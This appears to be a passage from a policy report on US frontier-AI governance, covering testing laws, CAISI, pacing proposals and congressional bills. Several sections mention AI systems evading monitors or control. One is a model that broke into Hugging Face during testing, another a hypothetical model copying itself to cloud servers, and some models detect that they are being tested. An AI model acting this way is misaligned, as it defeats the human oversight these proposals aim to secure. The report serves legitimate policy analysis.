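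| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips, chip production by many more suppliers, training spread across small sites, failed limits on research, society's dependence on AI, and a more divided world |
| Reversible | Tampering with monitoring equipment, AI companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible penalties |

More efficient training alone could make a computing threshold ineffective. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The American state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If a model takes that many to train today, an equally capable one would take a thousandth as many in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about 20 months at the faster one.

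A finished model is even harder to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it, but anyone with a copy can run it on just a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

A serious objection to waiting for clear evidence that AI has become too dangerous is that the clearest evidence would be a dangerous model that someone had already built. Barnett adds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and therefore advises governments to act early.

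Governments might also have very little warning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen once AI did all AI research. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper uses a quantity, r, that compares the growth of this automated workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. The data are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration. But if it happened, AI would advance as much during a six-month inquiry as it would in five years at today's pace.

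Barnett's remedy is also a form of preparation. He would have governments find out where AI chips are, and require new chips to report their location and developers to report their models' abilities. He would also limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. That is a heavier burden than anything Winter and Bullock propose, and it would fall partly on companies that have nothing to do with frontier models. Governments content with reporting or liability rules would need less of this monitoring, as Barnett accepts, and their opportunity to act would shrink more slowly.

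### A body that can coordinate the response

The United States has had a coordinating body since 4 October 2026, when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they report to the president and his chief of staff.

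Three weeks later, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposed a different kind of body, a bipartisan commission to work out what Congress should require. Baird advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration and is now at the Center for American Progress.

| | Super Intelligence Force | Baird's commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The president | Congress |
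| Members | Four senior officials | Congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and company and public-interest representatives |
| Task | Coordinate federal work on AI, keep America's lead and deal with outside groups | Advise on the government's role, companies' duties and their enforcement, information sharing, and alliances |
| Deadline | None announced | First report within six months |
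| Power over companies | None announced | None |

The Force's job has become a little clearer since the announcement. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would examine existing law and what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. El Cronista also found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* reports that by November Clayton's responsibilities included "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with him against foreign spies, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

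The Force can move faster than a commission because its leaders already run agencies. But the president can ignore or dissolve it, and he has ruled out federal regulation. A commission could build support for a law that outlasts his presidency, but it would only give advice.

Baird's own precedents show that a report's effect depends heavily on what happens after it. After the Cold War, a commission urged the intelligence agencies to turn to threats such as terrorism, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 still happened years later. In her better example, the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a private task force in April 2002. Within six months, the task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began to carry it out before Congress wrote it into law.

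If the new Congress set up Baird's commission in January 2027, the first report would arrive in July. She therefore wants Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies without waiting for the report. The commission proposed in a bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would take longer. According to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, it would deal mainly with work and the economy, report on expected labour market changes after seven months, and make its final recommendations after thirteen.

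The president can put one office in charge of the federal response by executive decision. A congressional commission needs an act of Congress and a small budget. Neither could give orders to companies unless a statute gave it that power.

### CAISI's staff and access

CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a staff of 184 and at least $84 million, more than five times the current budget. The America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, according to Winter and Bullock.

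Only Congress can provide that much new money. It would also need to let CAISI hire differently, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Federal agencies can already borrow staff from other institutions, and Winter and Bullock suggest extending that scheme to experts from private companies. They also want Congress to write CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a president to close it or change its purpose.

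IFP considers CAISI's independence and working methods more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the companies. It also wants the White House to make the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, the government's lead on frontier AI. The president has instead put an intelligence chief, Clayton, in charge of the Force. Clayton has better access to secret information about threats, but CAISI has more experience testing models, so the Force will need its help.

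Staff can do little without access to models, and CAISI, like Britain's institute, has access only by agreement with developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's defences. A government can get access by agreement while relations are good, but it needs a law requiring companies to provide access if it is to keep it when a developer has something to hide.

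CAISI would also need to know what happens before a model is ready for testing. Companies use new models in their own research first, so automated AI research could advance a long way before outsiders noticed. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast models improve and how staff oversee them. Some companies already measure this. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A government that relied on annual reports could learn of such a change most of a year late.

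The state laws do not require these figures. IFP recommends that companies publish such data voluntarily, but wants Congress to require them to disclose how they manage the risks. It supports the reporting provisions of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill under which developers would regularly send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report when an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such a report would come close to an early warning, but only if the developer was looking for the ability.

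Employees may notice dangers that official reports leave out. California's new protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would also protect other employees who told an agency about a substantial and specific danger. The bill would put another legal duty on companies, but only a duty not to punish employees for reporting.

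### Working out what an emergency would require

Governments often plan for emergencies by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. Britain's official list put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) argues that ranking risks this way suits AI especially badly, because experts disagree so widely about what is likely.

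They adapt a method that defence planners already use. Capability-based planning starts with many different emergencies and works out what the government would have to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the outcome, and looked for scenarios that covered the eight possible combinations. This guards against a lopsided list. In an American set from the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.
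2. They listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model.
3. They judged whether a scenario called for a capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps noticeably without severe side effects. A "decisive" rule counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis.

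Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked first or nearly first under most rules. If that result holds, a government could start on coordination before its officials agree about which AI risks are real. Meetings and phone lists would help in almost any crisis but would rarely end one. Under the decisive rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed models ranked first with 32 percent.

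The team judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities it rated. Existing institutions could handle more of the response to a biological or cyber attack than to a loss of control over AI. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so a government with half of them might achieve very little.

This was a trial of the method, and its rankings are weak evidence. The full grid pairs 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, for 1,820 judgements. The team did the rating itself, covered a fifth of the grid, and rated each capability at most twice. The method also does not establish what any particular government can already do or when it should act.

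Even so, officials could use the approach now. One of the team's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency order the cloud company to shut the machines down. In July, Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion into its systems itself.

The executive branch can decide to name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and rehearse the response, which would take little money. Clayton's instructions to plan for AI threats already cover this. One good reason to rehearse is that the exercise might reveal that nobody can lawfully order the cloud company to act. Congress would then have to create that power.

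### Government's own use of AI

Officials will also need to work faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, imagines the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI in government, so that officials can use it to analyse problems and compare options.

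Better tools will not speed up a decision when a procedure requires a wait. The same paper suggests that a rule requiring 15 days' notice of certain meetings may have delayed emergency approval of a COVID-19 vaccine. An AI system could have summarised the trial results in minutes, but the committee would still have had to wait for the notice period to end. Agencies should therefore look for such rules before an emergency and decide which ones they could safely suspend.

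Greater use of AI could also make government more dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI takes over key state functions, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Officials can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system might not. Winter and Bullock suggest testing how reliably AI systems refuse such orders, then prohibiting officials from using the systems that do badly.

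Agencies can buy AI tools and train staff through executive decisions and ordinary budgets. A limit that a future president could not cancel alone requires a law, but that law would bind officials rather than AI companies.

### Pacing as a prepared response

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government in July for an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP, which counts more than 1,300 signatories, identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the ability to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

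IFP found decent evidence for rapid progress towards automation, including a METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It found less evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress overall. In August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration, but pretraining scores that OpenAI published in November have strengthened the case. IFP considers the other two claims plausible but hard to measure. It concludes that they justify preparing, but not yet slowing anything down.

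"Pacing" could mean anything from a brief delay to a complete halt, so IFP proposes a two-part design. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or researching ways to make models safer and society harder to harm. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

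This answers part of the objection that pacing would deprive the public of new medicines and economic growth, because people could keep using existing models and developers could find new uses for them. Companies could shift computing power to those uses, since IFP reports that the leading companies now use more of it to develop their next models than to serve the public. The public would still lose out if the discoveries people wanted most depended on the next model.

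IFP groups its 23 recommendations into seven areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Main steps | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Data on automated AI research, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Voluntary publication, and legal duties on developers |
| Government expertise | 3 | A larger CAISI, clear roles for agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI | Money from Congress and executive decisions |
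| Risk guidelines | 1 | Thresholds and planned responses, written by CAISI | An executive decision |
| Verification | 6 | Test hardware, prizes, a data centre whose use outsiders can check | Executive decisions, research money, and help from industry and donors |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger cyber defences, early detection of new diseases, screening of DNA orders | Executive decisions, money, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers |
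| A longer American lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, protection from copying and theft, more electricity and data centres | Existing export powers and new laws |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China, joint work by national AI institutes | Executive decisions |

Eight of the 23 proposals call on Congress to act, but only one would require frontier developers to disclose anything about their models. Most of the preparation could therefore begin without regulating them. Carrying out the response in IFP's if-then plan, however, probably needs binding law. IFP writes of "incentivizing" developers to move their resources, but a company about to automate its own research might expect to gain more from doing so than any subsidy could offer. Companies that followed voluntary guidelines together might also face antitrust suits, which a legal duty would largely prevent.

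Choosing the thresholds would be difficult too. Barnett doubts that anyone can yet measure how close a model is to danger. Developers also have an interest in the result, and Anthropic replaced its own threshold for automated research when its models approached it. CAISI could set the thresholds more credibly, which is another reason to build up its staff first. A wrong threshold would do less damage if crossing it led only to an inspection and a short delay.

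IFP spends the most effort on the objection about China. A threat of legal action might be enough to enforce pacing at home, but the United States would want proof that Chinese developers were slowing down as well. Engineers are working on ways to provide it. For example, devices that record a data centre's power use could show whether it was training a model, without revealing the model. By one optimistic estimate, barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. IFP wants CAISI to lead a consortium with industry to develop them. Agencies could also start offering prizes soon, because they already have the legal authority to do so.

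It would also lengthen America's lead over China from about eight months, by its estimate, to more than two years in the best case. American developers could use a longer lead to slow down safely, but they would have to choose to. Tighter chip controls could also make China less willing to cooperate. And the proposals for more electricity and data centres would speed up AI whether or not anyone agreed to limit its pace.

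Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse a badly designed pacing mechanism to slow every developer except one it favours. Published thresholds and court review would make such misuse harder. CAISI's proposed direct line to the White House could increase the risk, because the officials who judge whether a company had crossed a threshold would be closer to the president's political interests.

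CAISI could start writing the guidelines as soon as the administration told it to. But President Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He also blamed "negative forces" for the concerns behind Amodei's call for pacing.

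## What mandatory testing of frontier models would involve

Most proposals for binding AI laws in the United States centre on testing. Developers would have to let outsiders test frontier models for a short list of catastrophic dangers, and under the stronger proposals the government could keep an unsafe model off the market.

### Why Amodei moved from disclosure to testing

Until 2026 Anthropic lobbied mainly for disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He thought a detailed law would probably create pointless paperwork and miss the worst risks, whereas disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise rules.

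Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws convinced him that "later" had arrived. He now wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. He adds that the most powerful AI may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he thinks it is too early to write them.

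Critics of early regulation recommend waiting for evidence. Amodei wants evaluators to test for four dangers, but Mythos supplied evidence of only one of them, cyberattack. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow". By his own reasoning, the case for binding rules was strongest for cyberattack when he published the essay in June. The break-in at Hugging Face in July strengthened the case for rules on loss of control as well.

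### One model from training to release

Suppose Congress has passed the law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in a framework published with Amodei's essay, and a large developer is training a new model.

The law would apply if a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and its developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that a revenue test alone would exclude. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

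The developer must then test the model in four areas. The framework leaves the methods open, but developers already use tests like these:

- for biological weapons, comparing how well novices do laboratory tasks with and without the model's help
- for cyberattacks, setting the model to break into a simulated company network
- for loss of control, giving an AI agent an opportunity to evade its monitors and watching whether it takes it
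- for automated research that could speed up the other three dangers, giving the model tasks from the developer's own research

Next, an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer reads the unredacted risk report, works with the most capable models and can question the staff. The evaluator then publishes a review that states whether it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk. Anthropic worries that companies will shop for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that the government rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random.

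Despite Amodei's comparison with aircraft, the framework lets the developer release a model before this review. The developer must publish a summary of its own tests at release, but the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which the developer has to produce only every six months. A dangerous model could therefore be in public use for months before an evaluator objects to it.

The agency can step in if the developer has not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

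The FRONTIER Act describes the power to block in more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers would hire a government-licensed evaluator. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding.

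The developer could appeal the order at an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify it, and then in the federal courts in Washington. Defying the order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Fines that large could change a developer's decision, while California's $1 million maximum could not.

The duties continue after release. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give them 72 hours, or 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life is in danger. The two proposals differ more in how they define an incident than in their deadlines. Like Illinois, Anthropic counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill omits that condition, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report July's break-in.

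If a released model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it by switching off access. The secretary's order must state what the developer has to do to get the model back on the market.

### How the other proposals differ

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require all of the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

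By September OpenAI went further, with Lehane calling for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. But he still presented the June blueprint, under which nobody can block a release, as the path to a federal law.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with a standards body of experts that tests frontier models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. The body could begin without waiting for Congress and improve the tests before any law relied on them. But a developer that expected to fail could decline to join until membership became compulsory.

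The most recent proposal came from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, in an open letter to the incoming Congress on 4 December. *Bill Gates urges Congress to regulate AI now* (Fried, 2026) reports that Gates wants developers to share their safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and regulators to have the power to enforce restrictions. Vesti.bg's *„Много работни места ще изчезнат“* adds that he would require safety tests and reports of serious incidents. Gates endorsed the proposals of both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, although Anthropic and OpenAI had disagreed in June about whether the government should be able to block a model.

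| Proposal | Who tests | Is it compulsory? | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June | A government agency, or private organisations it authorises | Yes | The government can block or reverse it |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Yes | The developer, but an agency can seek a ban |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI, with regular checks by certified private assessors | Yes, once CAISI is ready | The developer |
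| Hassabis's standards body | Experts | Not at first | The developer, while membership is voluntary |
| Gates's letter, December | The developer, which shares the results | Yes | The developer, within restrictions that regulators enforce |

### What an aircraft has to pass

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft because engineers agree on what counts as failure. A wing has to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. A full cabin has to empty within 90 seconds, in the dark, with half the exits closed. A failure that would destroy the aircraft has to be rare enough to expect only about once in a billion flight hours.

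No comparable standards exist for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's blueprint line by line, found that the blueprint's main requirements depend on methods and institutions that do not exist. Testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress towards improving itself, and even tests for weapons and hacking skills lack common methods. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would test.

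The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators an even harder task, because it defines acceptable safety as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator would therefore have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an epidemic. Unlike a test of whether a wing breaks, this judgment could lead two competent evaluators to opposite answers without either having made a mistake.

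More testing would help only up to a point. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that an agent escapes its controls in fewer than one run in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 runs with no escapes, because if the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in that many runs would be (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰’⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Testers could manage that many runs, but an agent that people run a million times a day could meet the standard and still escape almost 100 times a day.

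Relying on the result also means assuming that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, but models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Aircraft engineers calculate risk from the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts instead of flying a prototype for a billion hours. Nobody can yet calculate a language model's risk from its parts. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, concedes that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful (the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

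Aviation regulation, however, began before standards were mature. Congress required federal certification of aircraft in 1926, when flying was still very dangerous, and investigators improved the rules after each crash. That history supports starting with imperfect tests, but it is a weaker guide for rare catastrophes, because a country cannot learn from a long series of them.

Today's immature tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If an evaluator watches a model take over a well-defended network, the danger is clear even without an agreed failure standard. But many results would currently be unclear. In those cases, a law that requires approval before release would keep the model off the market, while a law that requires the government to prove danger would allow its release. The choice between these laws therefore matters more than the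 list of tests. Until the tests improve, proof of danger is the more workable basis for blocking a model, provided the government has the access it needs to look for danger.

### Who would do the testing

Anthropic acknowledges that a mature market of independent evaluators does not exist. The FRONTIER Act would give the government 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, but the Institute for Security and Technology expects the whole system to take years to build. The largest developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the first one able to take on clients got its licence.

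The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since only about five companies work at the frontier. The workload looks manageable. If each company released four covered models a year, and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would average fewer than two evaluations at a time. It would need spare staff for busy months, because OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer go ahead if its evaluation ran late.

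The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of leaving safety checks to the company that makes the product. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the aircraft's certification, including work on the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

An outside evaluator whom the developer pays may also be too lenient with its client. The FRONTIER Act addresses this well. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. Leniency towards one client would therefore put the evaluator's whole business at risk.

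### Models in use before their release

A test before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model involved was not yet public. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, has the same gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

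Other proposals would also cover a company's internal models and research. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. The FRONTIER Act would normally require the confidential summaries of risks from internal use every three months. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants quarterly figures on how far AI has automated a developer's research, and notice of any material change within four business days. Prompt notice would be useful because the field can change a lot within a quarter.

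Testing a model before the developer's own staff may use it would give the most protection. It would also slow research directly, so it is partly a form of pacing. But the test itself can be dangerous, as it was in July. A law on testing therefore also needs rules on where testers may run a model, what the model can access from there and who monitors it.

Lehane wants the law to require prompt notice to any organisation whose security a model breaches during development. That would have helped Hugging Face little in July, because OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in rather than slow to report it. Rules on monitoring would have helped more.

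### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards, so regulators have to decide before release.

Gates would prohibit releasing sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards, which in practice would ban open weights above some level of ability. Lehane does not want frontier safety rules to become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and that people who defend computer systems need open models.

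One standard could serve for both hosted and open-weight models if evaluators applied it honestly. Anthropic's framework considers a model's risk as deployed, with its safeguards active. For an open-weight model, an evaluator should assume that users will remove the safeguards, so the same model might pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by treating the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report on the risks. Neither approach would recall an open model that a Chinese developer had already published.

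### Political abuse and the companies' interests

After June's export controls, Anthropic has particular reason to fear that a president would use a blocking power against a company he dislikes. Its framework offers three protections. The agency might have to go to court to impose any penalty, could act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models the same way.

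Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. That would limit the secret and informal pressure that the administration has used so far. But a president could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign policy. And an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would license evaluators.

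A government can also abuse the power to block a release by not using it. Court review protects a developer from an unfair order, but it doesn't stop a company the president favours from releasing a dangerous model. Publishing evaluations would protect better against this, because everyone could see what the agency had chosen to ignore. OpenAI's blueprint avoids unfair blocking by giving nobody the power to block, which leaves the decision with the company that would profit from the release.

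Each company's proposal also fits its own situation. Anthropic already publishes regular risk reports, so requiring them would add little to its work. OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report only incidents involving deployed models, and would replace state laws on the same risks. Neither company's June definition of an incident clearly covers July's break-in, but both were written before it happened, and Anthropic's closely follows existing state law.

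This is a reason to check the details rather than reject the proposals. Some of them go against the companies' interests. Anthropic proposes letting evaluators publish their disagreements with it and scaling fines with worldwide revenue. Legislators can keep those parts and write their own definition of an incident.

### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June with four other members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its current budget. The much narrower FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan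 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) confirms.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Two other bills appeared in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

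| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can block models that fail government standards, and can limit how fast abilities grow |
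| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Department of Energy | No release without taking part in the tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Nobody | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Its evaluators would test models both before developers used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others, so Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI under the act. CAISI could require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the tests would start in mid-2028, though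 the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, so later versions of the bill should allow the under secretary to lower it too.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is older, and the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but only Congress could approve it, which limits the agency's discretion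 but makes the definition slower to update.

A testing law assumes that officials can decide what to do with a model after developers have built it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban think superintelligence might be uncontrollable from the moment it exists, so a test after training could come too late. But to enforce a ban, officials would have to define superintelligence before anyone has seen it and decide which training run would produce it. They would have to stop a run because of a forecast, using the same immature science that makes testing hard.

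The idea has support beyond the left. NEPM reports that Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington event as Sanders. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bans on superintelligence among the measures gaining bipartisan support.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption may divide Congress more than testing does. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them. A ceiling gives developers one set of rules, while a floor protects stricter state laws but leaves developers with the differing state rules they complain about.

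OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only on the subjects the federal law covered, and only if that law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Obernolte and Trahan's July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary of 19 November replaced that ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift.

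Views on preempting state AI laws do not follow party lines. House Republican leaders have supported broad bans on state AI rules, and the Trump administration wants preemption. But Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led in holding AI companies to account while Congress did little.

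The best argument for a federal floor is timing. Congress can displace state laws quickly, but CAISI will need years to develop tests and certify assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap between the end of state laws and the start of a working federal system. For instance, the July FRONTIER Act would have given large developers at least a year to publish a safety plan. If its preemption clause had applied immediately to existing laws, California's duty to publish such a plan could have lapsed long before the federal one began. If Congress wants a single national standard, it can avoid the gap by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

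### What the new Congress could pass over a veto

Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump opposes new AI laws, so the sponsors have to plan for a veto.

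| | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes in favour. Eleven Republican senators is a lot for a licensing system to win, and only one Republican has put her name to any of the three December bills. Narrower measures, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more money for CAISI, have a better chance. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told WFTV that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

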